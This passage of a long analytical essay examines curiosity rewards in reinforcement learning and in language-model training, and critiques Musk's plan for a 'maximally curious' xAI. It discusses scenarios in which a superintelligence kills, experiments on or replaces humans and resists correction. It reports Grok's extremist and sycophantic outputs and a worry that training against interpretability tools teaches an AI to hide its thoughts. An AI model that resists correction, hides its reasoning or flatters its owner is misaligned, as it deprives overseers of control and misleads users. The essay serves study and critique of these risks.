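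r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where η is a constant that sets the scale.

In a nine-room maze from the game Doom, a curious agent earned a point only for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. It learned to find the vest every time, while the same agent without curiosity never did. It also succeeded when white noise filled 40% of its view, because its actions had no effect on the noise. In Super Mario Bros., with no reward from the game, a curious agent crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it already knew.

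*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The researchers gave the agents no score and no signal that a game had ended. The agents still scored higher than random play in 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers summarized the frames. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, they did worse than random play.

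The researchers suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers make new things appear as players progress. Nobody has arranged a city or a laboratory to show an AI new things as it makes progress.

Even in games, curiosity doesn't always lead an agent to play to win. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that in Pong, a simple tennis game, a curious agent tried to prolong the game rather than win. When the agent controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game's software malfunctioned. An AI that found human affairs interesting might likewise want them to continue without caring how they turned out for the people involved.

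### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues also built an environment to test a known weakness of prediction-error rewards. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a point for reaching a goal in the farthest room. With a curiosity reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time, though it never found the goal without one. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

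The summaries that Pathak's team designed leave out noise that the agent can't affect, but this agent controls when the picture changes. Because it can't control what the new picture shows, it can produce a new prediction error at any time.

A curious agent can get stuck even when there is no television in its environment. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) put an agent with Pathak's curiosity reward in randomly generated mazes where one of the standard actions fires a gun. The agent learned to "entertain itself by firing until it runs out of ammunition". With no outside reward, it scored 72 on a measure of maze coverage, while an agent without curiosity scored 191. Removing the gun barely helped, because the agent then tended to stay close to walls with varied textures.

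Savinov's team rewarded the agent only for sights that take more than a few steps to reach from anything it remembers. A gunshot or a new channel is one step away, so the agent earns nothing for it. With this reward, coverage rose to 475. The reward builds in the researchers' judgement that something too easy to reach isn't interesting. That is sensible in a maze, but an agent would also earn nothing for turning the page of a book.

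The researchers also covered a quarter of the agent's view with a television. The table shows the average score when each visit to a goal is worth ten points.

| Television | No curiosity | Reward for prediction error | Reward for hard-to-reach sights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| One of 30 pictures, changed by the agent | 8.5 | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| Static that changes at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 18.7 |
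| Static that the agent changes | 9.8 | 7.6 | 14.8 |

When the television showed static that the agent could change, the prediction-error agent lost 68% of its score, but the agent without curiosity lost 64%. Most of the loss therefore had a cause other than curiosity, perhaps that the television made the maze harder to see. The coverage scores are better evidence that the curiosity reward itself misdirects agents.

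### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having the agent predict something that does not depend on chance. They trained one network to predict the output of another, which has random, fixed weights and turns each frame into a list of numbers. The predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of frame and poor for new ones, so the prediction error can serve as a reward for novelty.

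The table gives average scores in six games where points are hard to find. All the agents also received the game's own score as a reward.

| Game | No curiosity | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
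| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The result in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player needs keys to get through rooms full of traps, was a breakthrough at the time. The prediction-error agent did badly there because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the controls sometimes repeat the previous action, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door, and it kept earning reward there as it would from a television showing unpredictable images.

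OpenAI called the new method "immune to the noisy-TV problem", but later tests contradicted this. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that in a maze with a television, agents trained this way got their highest curiosity rewards from the television. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains that random pictures keep supplying the imitating network with new input, so its error stays high. Researchers still use such televisions as a test, for example in *CIG* (2026).

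Once a curiosity-driven agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and went in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. People also work hard to keep disasters rare, so disasters would attract an agent that valued rarity. The game agent had little reason to be careful, since its curiosity rewards continued after it died and dying only meant starting again.

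### Failures that better training would not fix

A more capable agent might not have these habits, so Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, studied agents that maximize their rewards perfectly. They imagined a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action locks the machine into one of two modes for good. In *inspection*, the agent finds out if the alarm is ever going to sound, and the display then goes dark. In *play*, it learns nothing about the alarm, but the display stays on and shows digits that the agent controls and colours that change at random.

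An agent that maximizes surprise always chooses play. The first observation gives two bits of surprise in either mode, but in play the colours add another bit every time the display changes. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also chooses play if it looks at least 64 steps ahead. An agent rewarded for empowerment does too, because it can keep changing the digits. But an agent that maximizes the total information it gains about which world it is in will explore as well as possible if the list of possible worlds is finite.

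This supports Orseau's choice of information gain, but information gain is hard to compute for anything as complicated as a video game. Pathak's team wrote in 2017 that nobody had a practical way to measure an agent's learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes one and uses it to reward the agent for improving its model of its world.

We can't infer from any of these experiments what a superintelligent agent with a curiosity reward would do, because an agent in a simulated maze can do little more than watch the television.

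### A bonus for language models

Curiosity has a more modest role in training language models. To improve a model's mathematics, developers often have it write many solutions to a problem, then automatically check the final answers and reinforce the solutions that got them right. The model tends to settle too early on a few familiar approaches. It is also unlikely to find a long solution by luck, because the chance of sampling a correct one falls exponentially with length (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

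Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a bonus B for solutions that the model itself finds surprising, measured by how improbable it considers each word on average. If r is the ordinary reward for an answer, the total reward is

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB),

where α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of the ordinary reward, and ω shrinks during training. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1, κ is 2 and ω is 1. The bonus can then raise the total to −0.5 at most, so the model can't make up for a wrong answer by writing something bizarre.

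The bonus raised a small model's average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2 to 50.6. When the researchers kept the bonus's weight, ω, constant instead of shrinking it, the average stayed at 48.2. The bonus helped this model only because the researchers capped it and then phased it out, and an AI that valued novelty as its final goal would have neither limit.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which makes it easier for people to know when to trust it. In ordinary training, that difference gradually disappeared. This is a safety benefit, but it doesn't show whether a curious AI would protect people.

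Other researchers also restrict novelty-seeking and use curiosity as a means to completing a task. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus for unusual reasoning only if the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty to stop a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), curiosity means that a phone assistant looks up information when it is unsure how an unfamiliar app works.

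Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that a bonus like the one in CDE is not curiosity, because it depends on the model's own words and not on how the world responds to its actions. In their view, a curious agent predicts what its actions will do, improves those predictions as it observes the results, chooses actions it expects to learn from, and retains what it learns. Given a new material to study, it would run the experiment that best distinguishes between its hypotheses, whereas current agents tend to generate many ideas and test them in arbitrary order. If they are right, we can infer very little from the results in mathematics about an AI that valued learning for its own sake.

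### Who decides what is interesting?

Amayuelas and colleagues add that a fully curious agent would choose its own questions. Researchers in *open-ended* AI pursue this aim by trying to build systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. Such a system must distinguish worthwhile novelty from trivial novelty, and the television experiments show that a simple formula can do this badly.

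One answer is to use human judgements of what is interesting. *OMNI* (2023) approximates these with language models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compared the judgements of people and language models on 2,500 pairs of images and found that they partly agreed.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) found that judgements of which theorems are interesting are largely shared, though individual authors have their own preferences. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach these judgements to a machine. But the paper warns that a language model may rate a theorem highly because it has memorised that the theorem became famous, which would not help it judge a new one.

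*A Matter of Interest* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It compared people's and language models' ratings of mathematics problems. The models that agreed best with people on human-written problems were not reliably the ones that agreed best on problems written by a language model. An open-ended system would mostly be judging machine-made work, so relying on a model that did well on human work might still mislead it.

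### Novelty against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether people can predictably control a system they value for its creativity. People only need to run an open-ended search if they can't list in advance everything it would find, which means they also can't check all the results for danger beforehand.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that the problem grows over time. The system's behaviour and objectives can change as it runs, so rules that suited it at the start may stop working, and people have to keep revising them. This is a serious difficulty for a proposal to give an AI the right curiosity once and then leave it alone.

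The conflict is less severe when a system can affect the world only in limited ways. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can produce surprising results even if all it can do is send proofs to a checker. A system that also runs experiments or redesigns itself is much harder to control. So far the case for this conflict rests mainly on argument, since the experiments described here measured scores, coverage and accuracy, not harm to people.

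*OMNI* suggests updating the model of what is interesting with feedback from people or other AI systems, so that it is less likely to choose dangerous tasks, but leaves open how well this would work. Without such feedback, human judgements of interest provide little protection. People find wars, epidemics and shipwrecks fascinating, so an AI that had learned only what interests people could have a reason to cause such events.

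## A maximally curious AI: Musk's plan for xAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has proposed curiosity as the main safeguard for superintelligent AI. He founded xAI in 2023 to build such an AI. The company makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX. Schmidhuber and Orseau defined their curious agents with equations, but Musk has described his AI almost entirely in interviews, and the description keeps changing.

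### From curiosity to freedom

At xAI's launch in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He explained that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) also reports Musk saying that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than people.

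Musk preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a moral code could flip into its opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. The idea is that a model that has learned to play a good character can also play the opposite one, and could easily switch.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He saw little evidence that training an AI to hold a value could flip it to the opposite, since training ChatGPT to be anti-Nazi had made it anti-Nazi. But in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it praise Nazis. Alexander's other reply still holds, though. If values can flip, so can curiosity, which would produce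 an AI that wants to replace "repulsively-interesting cities" with moon dust.

By 2026 Musk had added other values. In January, on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he named three things that matter: truth to keep an AI sane, curiosity to "foster any form of sentience", and a sense of beauty. In July he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that an AI should care about humanity, but that truth-seeking and curiosity mattered most for safety. In October, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he again expected a curious AI to want to see humanity develop and settle other planets, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026).

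In December Musk endorsed a different objective for AI, maximizing the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. He said he had heard the idea years earlier at a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the interview, adds that he wants to teach AI to value freedom of thought, free speech and merit. This goal is close to empowerment and protects people more directly than curiosity does, but it is also the kind of moral code Musk set out to avoid.

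### The argument in six steps

Musk gave the fullest version of his argument from curiosity in February 2026, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Patel published the interview as *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. To understand the universe, an AI has to exist, and it has to be intelligent and curious. Musk thinks it probably has to be conscious too.
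2. It will therefore want intelligence to last, to grow and to take many forms.
3. Humanity is part of the universe, so such an AI will want to know where humanity goes next.
4. Eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little, perhaps a few more identical robots or solar cells.
5. It would also cost the AI the information associated with humanity, including how people would have developed.
6. So an AI that wants to understand the universe will keep humanity going and want to see it expand.

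An AI that needs intelligence to understand the universe doesn't need that intelligence to be human. Patel noticed this, and said that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed to be three different aims. Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and thinks humans will eventually have less than 1% of all intelligence. If intelligence is what matters, the loss of all humans would then remove less than 1% of it.

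Musk himself cares about more than understanding. He told Patel he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that he said in July that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness. In December he recalled falling out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who had called him a speciesist for insisting that humans, and not only machine minds, must survive. But an AI whose only goal was understanding would have no reason to agree with Musk that humans must survive.

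Much also depends on what it means to understand the universe. An AI that wants to keep learning, like Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, can value people as a source of discoveries, but one that wants to have no open questions may see them as a problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

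The best part of Musk's argument is its comparison of gains and losses. If an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, even a slight interest in them could be enough reason to do so. Like Schmidhuber's agent, the AI could also keep learning from living people after it had stored everything they had already produced.

But an AI could have a reason not to eliminate humanity without having a reason to help it expand, or to keep alive everyone who is living now. Musk says that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting, and something similar is true of people, though they differ from one another far more than robots from one production line do. Pollsters need to question only about a thousand people to learn roughly what a country thinks, and an AI might likewise learn most of what it wanted to know from a small part of humanity.

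### More interesting than rocks

Patel asked whether humans are "the most interesting collection of atoms". Musk answered that "we're more interesting than rocks". Patel replied that we are not as interesting as the things an AI could turn us into. Musk agreed that robots would do most of the colonizing of the galaxy, but thought that having slightly more of them wouldn't be worth losing humanity. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million varieties of robot. The conversation moved on to whether humans would stay in control before Musk answered.

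Mowshowitz likewise argues that an AI that wants variety would not have to build identical robots. Musk compares humanity only with dull alternatives such as Mars, not with whatever would best satisfy the AI's goal. Mowshowitz also notices that Musk starts with an AI that wants to understand the universe and ends with one that wants to watch interesting things. Even the second kind of AI would leave people alone to see what happens only if that were the best available way to get interesting results, and Musk gives no reason to think it is.

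This objection weakens Musk's hopes for expansion more than it weakens his case for survival. Patel himself allowed that the AI might keep humans on Earth while its robots took other star systems. A maximizer would have to choose between people and more interesting things only where both needed the same matter or energy, but it might well find a use for the matter and energy on Earth.

An AI that tried to make people as interesting as possible would also be bad for them. Shin compares Musk's plan with a 1967 short story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for ever. The story illustrates that an AI could value keeping people alive without valuing their happiness, though it isn't evidence about real machines.

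### Physicists and their governments

Patel also doubted that truth-seeking would make an AI care about people. Good physicists worked for the Soviet and Nazi governments, he argued, so an AI could be rigorous about physics and still be one that nobody would want in power. Musk answered that scientists who do physics within a system they can't escape don't necessarily believe in it. His example was the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row in Nazi Germany for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons.

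The example supports Patel. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but it released him after about two weeks, and he went back to work on the V-2 missile. Concentration camp prisoners assembled the missiles in an underground factory, and thousands of them died. Von Braun's correct understanding of physics did not help them. (Patel's own example of Werner Heisenberg is weaker, because Patel called him an enthusiastic Nazi, but Heisenberg never joined the party.) Musk's reply also assumes that the trapped scientist has decent values that the system prevents him from acting on, but an AI that cared only about truth would have no such values.

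Musk tends to treat seeking the truth and telling it as the same thing. Patel asked what would happen if an AI designed a rocket engine that people couldn't check. Training might then reward the AI for lying convincingly about the design. Musk said that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI can obey the laws of physics and still lie to humans. A test launch shows whether an engine works, but not whether the AI has told the engineers everything the engine does.

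Musk likes to cite HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate what could go wrong. In his telling, HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, so it decides to take them there dead. Musk concludes that making an AI lie, or giving it contradictory beliefs, can drive it insane. He repeated this in October, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

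However, HAL's orders in this version don't contradict each other. Dead astronauts can reach the monolith without learning anything about it, so the plan carries out both orders perfectly. Mowshowitz reads this as a story about an AI that gives people what they asked for rather than what they wanted. Killing the crew is a solution that the people giving the orders didn't foresee, and an AI with entirely true beliefs could have found it too.

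### Are chimpanzees safe?

Patel observed that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead made protected zones for them. He returned to the chimpanzee comparison in his July, October and December interviews, mostly to argue that humans could not give orders to a far more intelligent AI. In October he added that the AI probably wouldn't care enough to rule us, just as people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the forest, according to 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩*.

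Chimpanzees have not done well under this arrangement. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as endangered. Estimates of the wild population run from about 170,000 to 300,000, and there may have been a million in 1900. The western subspecies lost about 80% of its numbers between 1990 and 2014. The same percentage loss among humans would be 6.4 billion people. Most of the surviving western chimpanzees live outside national parks. People hunted chimpanzees for meat, cleared their forests for farms and mines, and infected them with diseases, though hardly anyone wanted to get rid of them.

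Scientists have also harmed chimpanzees to learn from them. American laboratories infected them with hepatitis and HIV and kept some of them in cages for decades. In 2011 an expert panel concluded that most of this research was unnecessary, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting it in 2015. Researchers were still curious about disease, but they had found other methods, and many people objected to how the animals lived. An AI with no values except curiosity could also turn to other methods, but it would never object to how its subjects lived.

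Jane Goodall spent decades watching wild chimpanzees in Tanzania and became one of their best-known defenders, so curiosity and care can go together. But she was fond of the chimpanzees and didn't need to infer from her curiosity that she should protect them.

The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. Humans are more varied than chimpanzees and can explain themselves, and an AI trained on human writing starts out much better placed to take an interest in us. But Musk's own uses of the comparison are not encouraging. In December he said that a superintelligence might see wars between nations the way we see fights between groups of chimpanzees, which we simply take notes on. An AI with that attitude would find a war interesting to watch and would have no reason to stop it.

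His two predictions are also hard to combine. An AI that cares too little about people to rule them may also care too little to keep a forest for them. Schmidhuber expects AI to be interested in people at first and indifferent to them later.

When The Economist's interviewer reminded Musk of his old prediction that people would at best be the AI's pet Labradors, he said that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures". Many Labradors are happy, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed. Musk's favourite picture of the future is Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after a prosperous humanity. Mowshowitz considers even that rather dystopian, because almost nothing the humans do makes any difference. Banks's machines are also fond of people, and curiosity would not guarantee that an AI was.

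### Experiments, control groups and simulations

Alexander feels "deep affection" for Musk's plan and thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI to have among others, but he objects to relying on it alone. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

Musk hopes for an age of plenty, but a curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness. If it found both interesting, it could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Researchers can't tell what a treatment does if they give it to everybody, so a curious AI would have a reason to treat people unequally.

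Even an AI that began by studying happy people would eventually learn what it wanted to know. Alexander compares this with scientists who built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and, once they knew, returned to measuring how long a rat will swim before it drowns. After a thousand years of watching people flourish, an AI might decide that intelligent lizards would be more interesting and replace people with them.

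Alexander also questions whether leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and then run simulations. It wouldn't care whether the simulated people were conscious. If crude ones took less computing power, it could use something like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

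This is the most serious of his examples, because Musk's argument assumes that the AI needs living people to find out what they will do. Musk could reply that a simulation leaves out whatever the AI has not yet understood, so the AI would occasionally have to check it against real people. That is a good reason to keep some people, but the AI could choose how many and in what conditions.

An AI may also be curious about aspects of humans that we don't value. Suppose the hardest thing to predict about humans was how their fingerprints form, while their cooking was easy to predict from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. This is far-fetched, but an agent that watches a television showing random pictures makes the same kind of mistake.

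Alexander doesn't show that any of these things would happen. His own prediction, that the AI would scan everyone, vaporize them and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator, is partly a joke. But Musk's plan depends on curiosity making such outcomes unlikely, and a curious AI could cause most of them without malfunctioning.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient means of producing truths. Most people spend most of their time on things that teach an observer nothing new, and a laboratory built from the same resources could run continuously.

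Musk could accept this and still argue that people use too few resources to be worth removing. But a strict maximizer would not give up even a small gain unless living people supplied something of at least equal value. It would also need a separate reason to spend resources on their happiness and freedom, since people can provide information in captivity too.

### Can anyone train an AI to be curious?

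Even if curiosity were a safe goal, xAI would still have to produce an AI that had it. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and penalizing other behaviour, and Alexander points out that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that earns rewards for acting curious. It finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. The table gives three goals it might have acquired, all consistent with this behaviour.

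| What the AI has learned to want | What it might do once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| To know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on what interests people | Empty the solar system, so that there is nothing left that it doesn't know |
| To learn about things that already exist | Forbid people to have children, who would only complicate matters |
| To observe complexity, as information theory defines it | Replace people with random noise |

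Nobody could tell which of these goals the AI had by watching it explore Guatemala. More tests would rule out some of the goals, but the most revealing test would require giving the AI the power to empty the solar system.

This difficulty affects every company and every goal, but Alexander thinks Musk's plan makes it worse for three reasons. First, developers can practise making AIs obedient on today's office work, but they have fewer chances to practise making them curious. Second, many researchers hope an AI slightly smarter than they are will help them control later ones, and a curious AI might prefer to study insects instead of helping. Third, and more speculatively, narrowly failing to instil the right kind of curiosity could be unusually bad, because an AI with something close to healthy curiosity might want to vivisect people.

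Musk's main technical answer is to look inside the AI. He told Patel that xAI was developing "debuggers" that could trace a mistake or an attempted deception to particular neurons, and then to the stage of training that caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools would address Alexander's problem because they might reveal a goal before it affected the AI's behaviour. Mowshowitz worries that Musk would train the AI against whatever the tools detected, which might only teach it to hide its thoughts better.

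In October Musk also said that people should write more hopeful stories about AI, because an AI that learns from many stories in which machines destroy humanity may absorb their hostility. Hopeful stories may help a little, but they could fit all three goals in the table.

Musk acknowledges that the plan might fail. He told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that Grok might not adhere to its mission, but that "if you try, it's better than not trying". Trying is better than giving the AI no values at all, but that doesn't show that curiosity is a better goal than obedience or concern for people.

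### What Grok has done

xAI's own product provides some evidence about how well the company can give an AI the character it wants. In July 2025 xAI's instructions to Grok allowed it to make politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. xAI apologized, and blamed an update that had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

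*If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Musk tried to correct Grok by changing its instructions and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. He admitted that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". It sometimes answered as though it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up what he or the company had said about controversial subjects. Musk then planned to train new versions on data without the material he thought had contaminated the old ones.

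Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, lists other failures. Grok ranted about white supremacist conspiracy theories and praised Musk to a suspicious degree, and an online encyclopedia that Musk created with Grok cited neo-Nazis. The article is openly hostile to Musk, but this behavior is odd for a truth-seeking AI. An AI that cared about truth would be hard to flatter and would not give its owner's opinions special weight.

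The safety framework xAI published in August 2025 allowed the company to release a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, an honesty test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. The framework had no comparable test for curiosity. According to Mowshowitz, xAI's safety team had left by early 2026. Musk responded that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI safety is everyone's job.

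All this is fairly discouraging evidence about whether developers can install a chosen value in an AI. xAI wanted an AI that followed the evidence, but the one it built sometimes deferred to its users or its owner instead. This doesn't show that curiosity is harder to install than other values, since other companies' chatbots have also misbehaved in ways nobody intended.

Grok's failures provide almost no evidence about whether curiosity would be a good value for an AI to have, since there is no sign that Grok posted antisemitic remarks because it was curious. A perfectly behaved Grok would not vindicate Musk's plan either, because a chatbot doesn't have the power to experiment on humanity. The relevant evidence consists of arguments, the small experiments with curiosity rewards, and what curious humans have done to other animals. Better training would not answer the objections to Musk's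 plan, because they apply to an AI that has exactly the curiosity he wants.

### Giving up control

Musk does not expect people to be able to correct the AI if he is wrong. He told Patel that if there is a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be "foolish" to assume that humans could keep control. He told The Economist that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself.

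In August 2026 he told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that loss of control was inevitable and that SpaceX therefore had to build such an AI before other companies did. Landymore finds this incomprehensible, since it shouldn't matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. The argument is more coherent if it means that when nobody can change an AI's values later, its starting values matter more, and so does the company that chooses them. But that justifies going first only if the company can choose those values reliably.

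Alexander argues that it is safer to train an AI to follow orders and then tell it to be maximally curious than to train it to be maximally curious from the beginning, because someone can still say "Stop!" to the first AI if it starts vivisecting people. He gives Musk credit for not wanting to be a dictator whose orders the AI follows, but Musk is already deciding, irreversibly, what the AI will want.

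Obedience also has dangers, because whoever gives the orders may give terrible ones. If Musk is right about the long run, orders will work only for a time, but people could use that time to find out what a curious AI does while they can still stop it.

In December Musk gave another reason to keep humans around: nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, and people, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could serve as a last line of defence if the machines failed. This reason is instrumental, and it would weaken as the machines became more reliable.

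The Economist's interviewer asked Musk about his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that robots would wipe out humanity. Musk said the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided to look on the bright side, since he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. He added that if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that people don't have to hope an AI will consider them worth keeping, because they can call for an international ban on building superintelligence. Governments may not agree to a ban, but it wouldn't depend on an AI finding people interesting.

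## What the cases share: when would such an AI keep people, and how?

The table summarizes whether people would survive, live well, be free and be able to correct the AI under each proposal. All rows except the one on Floridi's own theory assume a very capable AI that maximizes the thing named and values nothing else.

| What the AI values | Survival | Welfare | Freedom | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
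| Raw information | No, because noise scores higher | None | None | None |
| Healthy ecosystems (Leopold's maxim) | Perhaps a few million people | Only where it helps the ecosystem | Little | The AI would resist |
| Everything that exists, with Floridi's ranking | Yes | Left to theories of human rights | Left to theories of human rights | Uncertain, since the AI also has a claim to persist |
| A richer infosphere, maximized | Only if people rate above whatever could replace them | Only if it enriches the infosphere | Only if it enriches the infosphere | The AI would resist |
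| Logical depth | While people add depth more cheaply than machines | Only if happy people add more depth | Only if free people add more depth | The AI would resist |
| Depth relative to human history | An archive would do almost as well | No reason | No reason | The AI would resist |
| Human empowerment | Yes, though perhaps in altered bodies | Only where suffering limits options | Yes, but regardless of which options matter | Only as one option among many |
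| Compression progress | While people are the best source of new patterns | No direct reason | No direct reason | The AI would resist |
| Information gain | Until the AI has learned what people can teach | No direct reason | No direct reason | The AI would resist |
| "Maximal curiosity" (Musk) | Probably some people, while they interest it | Only if happy people are more interesting | Only if free people are more interesting | Musk does not expect it |

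In most rows, people survive only while they supply what the AI values better than any other use of the same matter and energy would. The main question for all these proposals is whether that would stay true for long.

### Unique, irreplaceable and cheap to keep

The best general argument that such an AI would keep people is that no two people are alike, and nobody can rebuild a person, a language or a civilization after losing it. People also keep producing new things, so they would still be valuable to an AI that had read everything they had written. And keeping them would use very little of a powerful AI's resources.

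Vidal and Delahaye argue that endangered species are irreplaceable because their members carry complexity that nobody could recover after an extinction. They add that complexity with no present use may matter later, as non-Euclidean geometry did when physicists needed it for the theory of relativity. An AI that is unsure what it will want to know in a thousand years therefore has a reason to put off destroying humanity, since it could never bring humanity back.

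*Epistle to the Successor*, a letter in this spirit, asks a future AI to spare humanity for reasons that do not depend on a human point of view, in the hope that the text will end up in training data. This is probably "a quixotic move", according to the letter's own introduction.

The cost of keeping people is easy to estimate. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*, about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

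π*R*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. People themselves need much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if crops turn only 1% of the light they receive into food, feeding everyone would take about one part in 2,000.

An AI that spared the Earth would also lose some time, because it would have to build its industry without wrecking the climate. The guess in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

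### Would it leave us the sunlight?

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that losing little by sparing the Earth would not give an AI a reason to spare it. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. An advanced AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and a gap for the Earth would give it slightly less energy for everything else it wanted.

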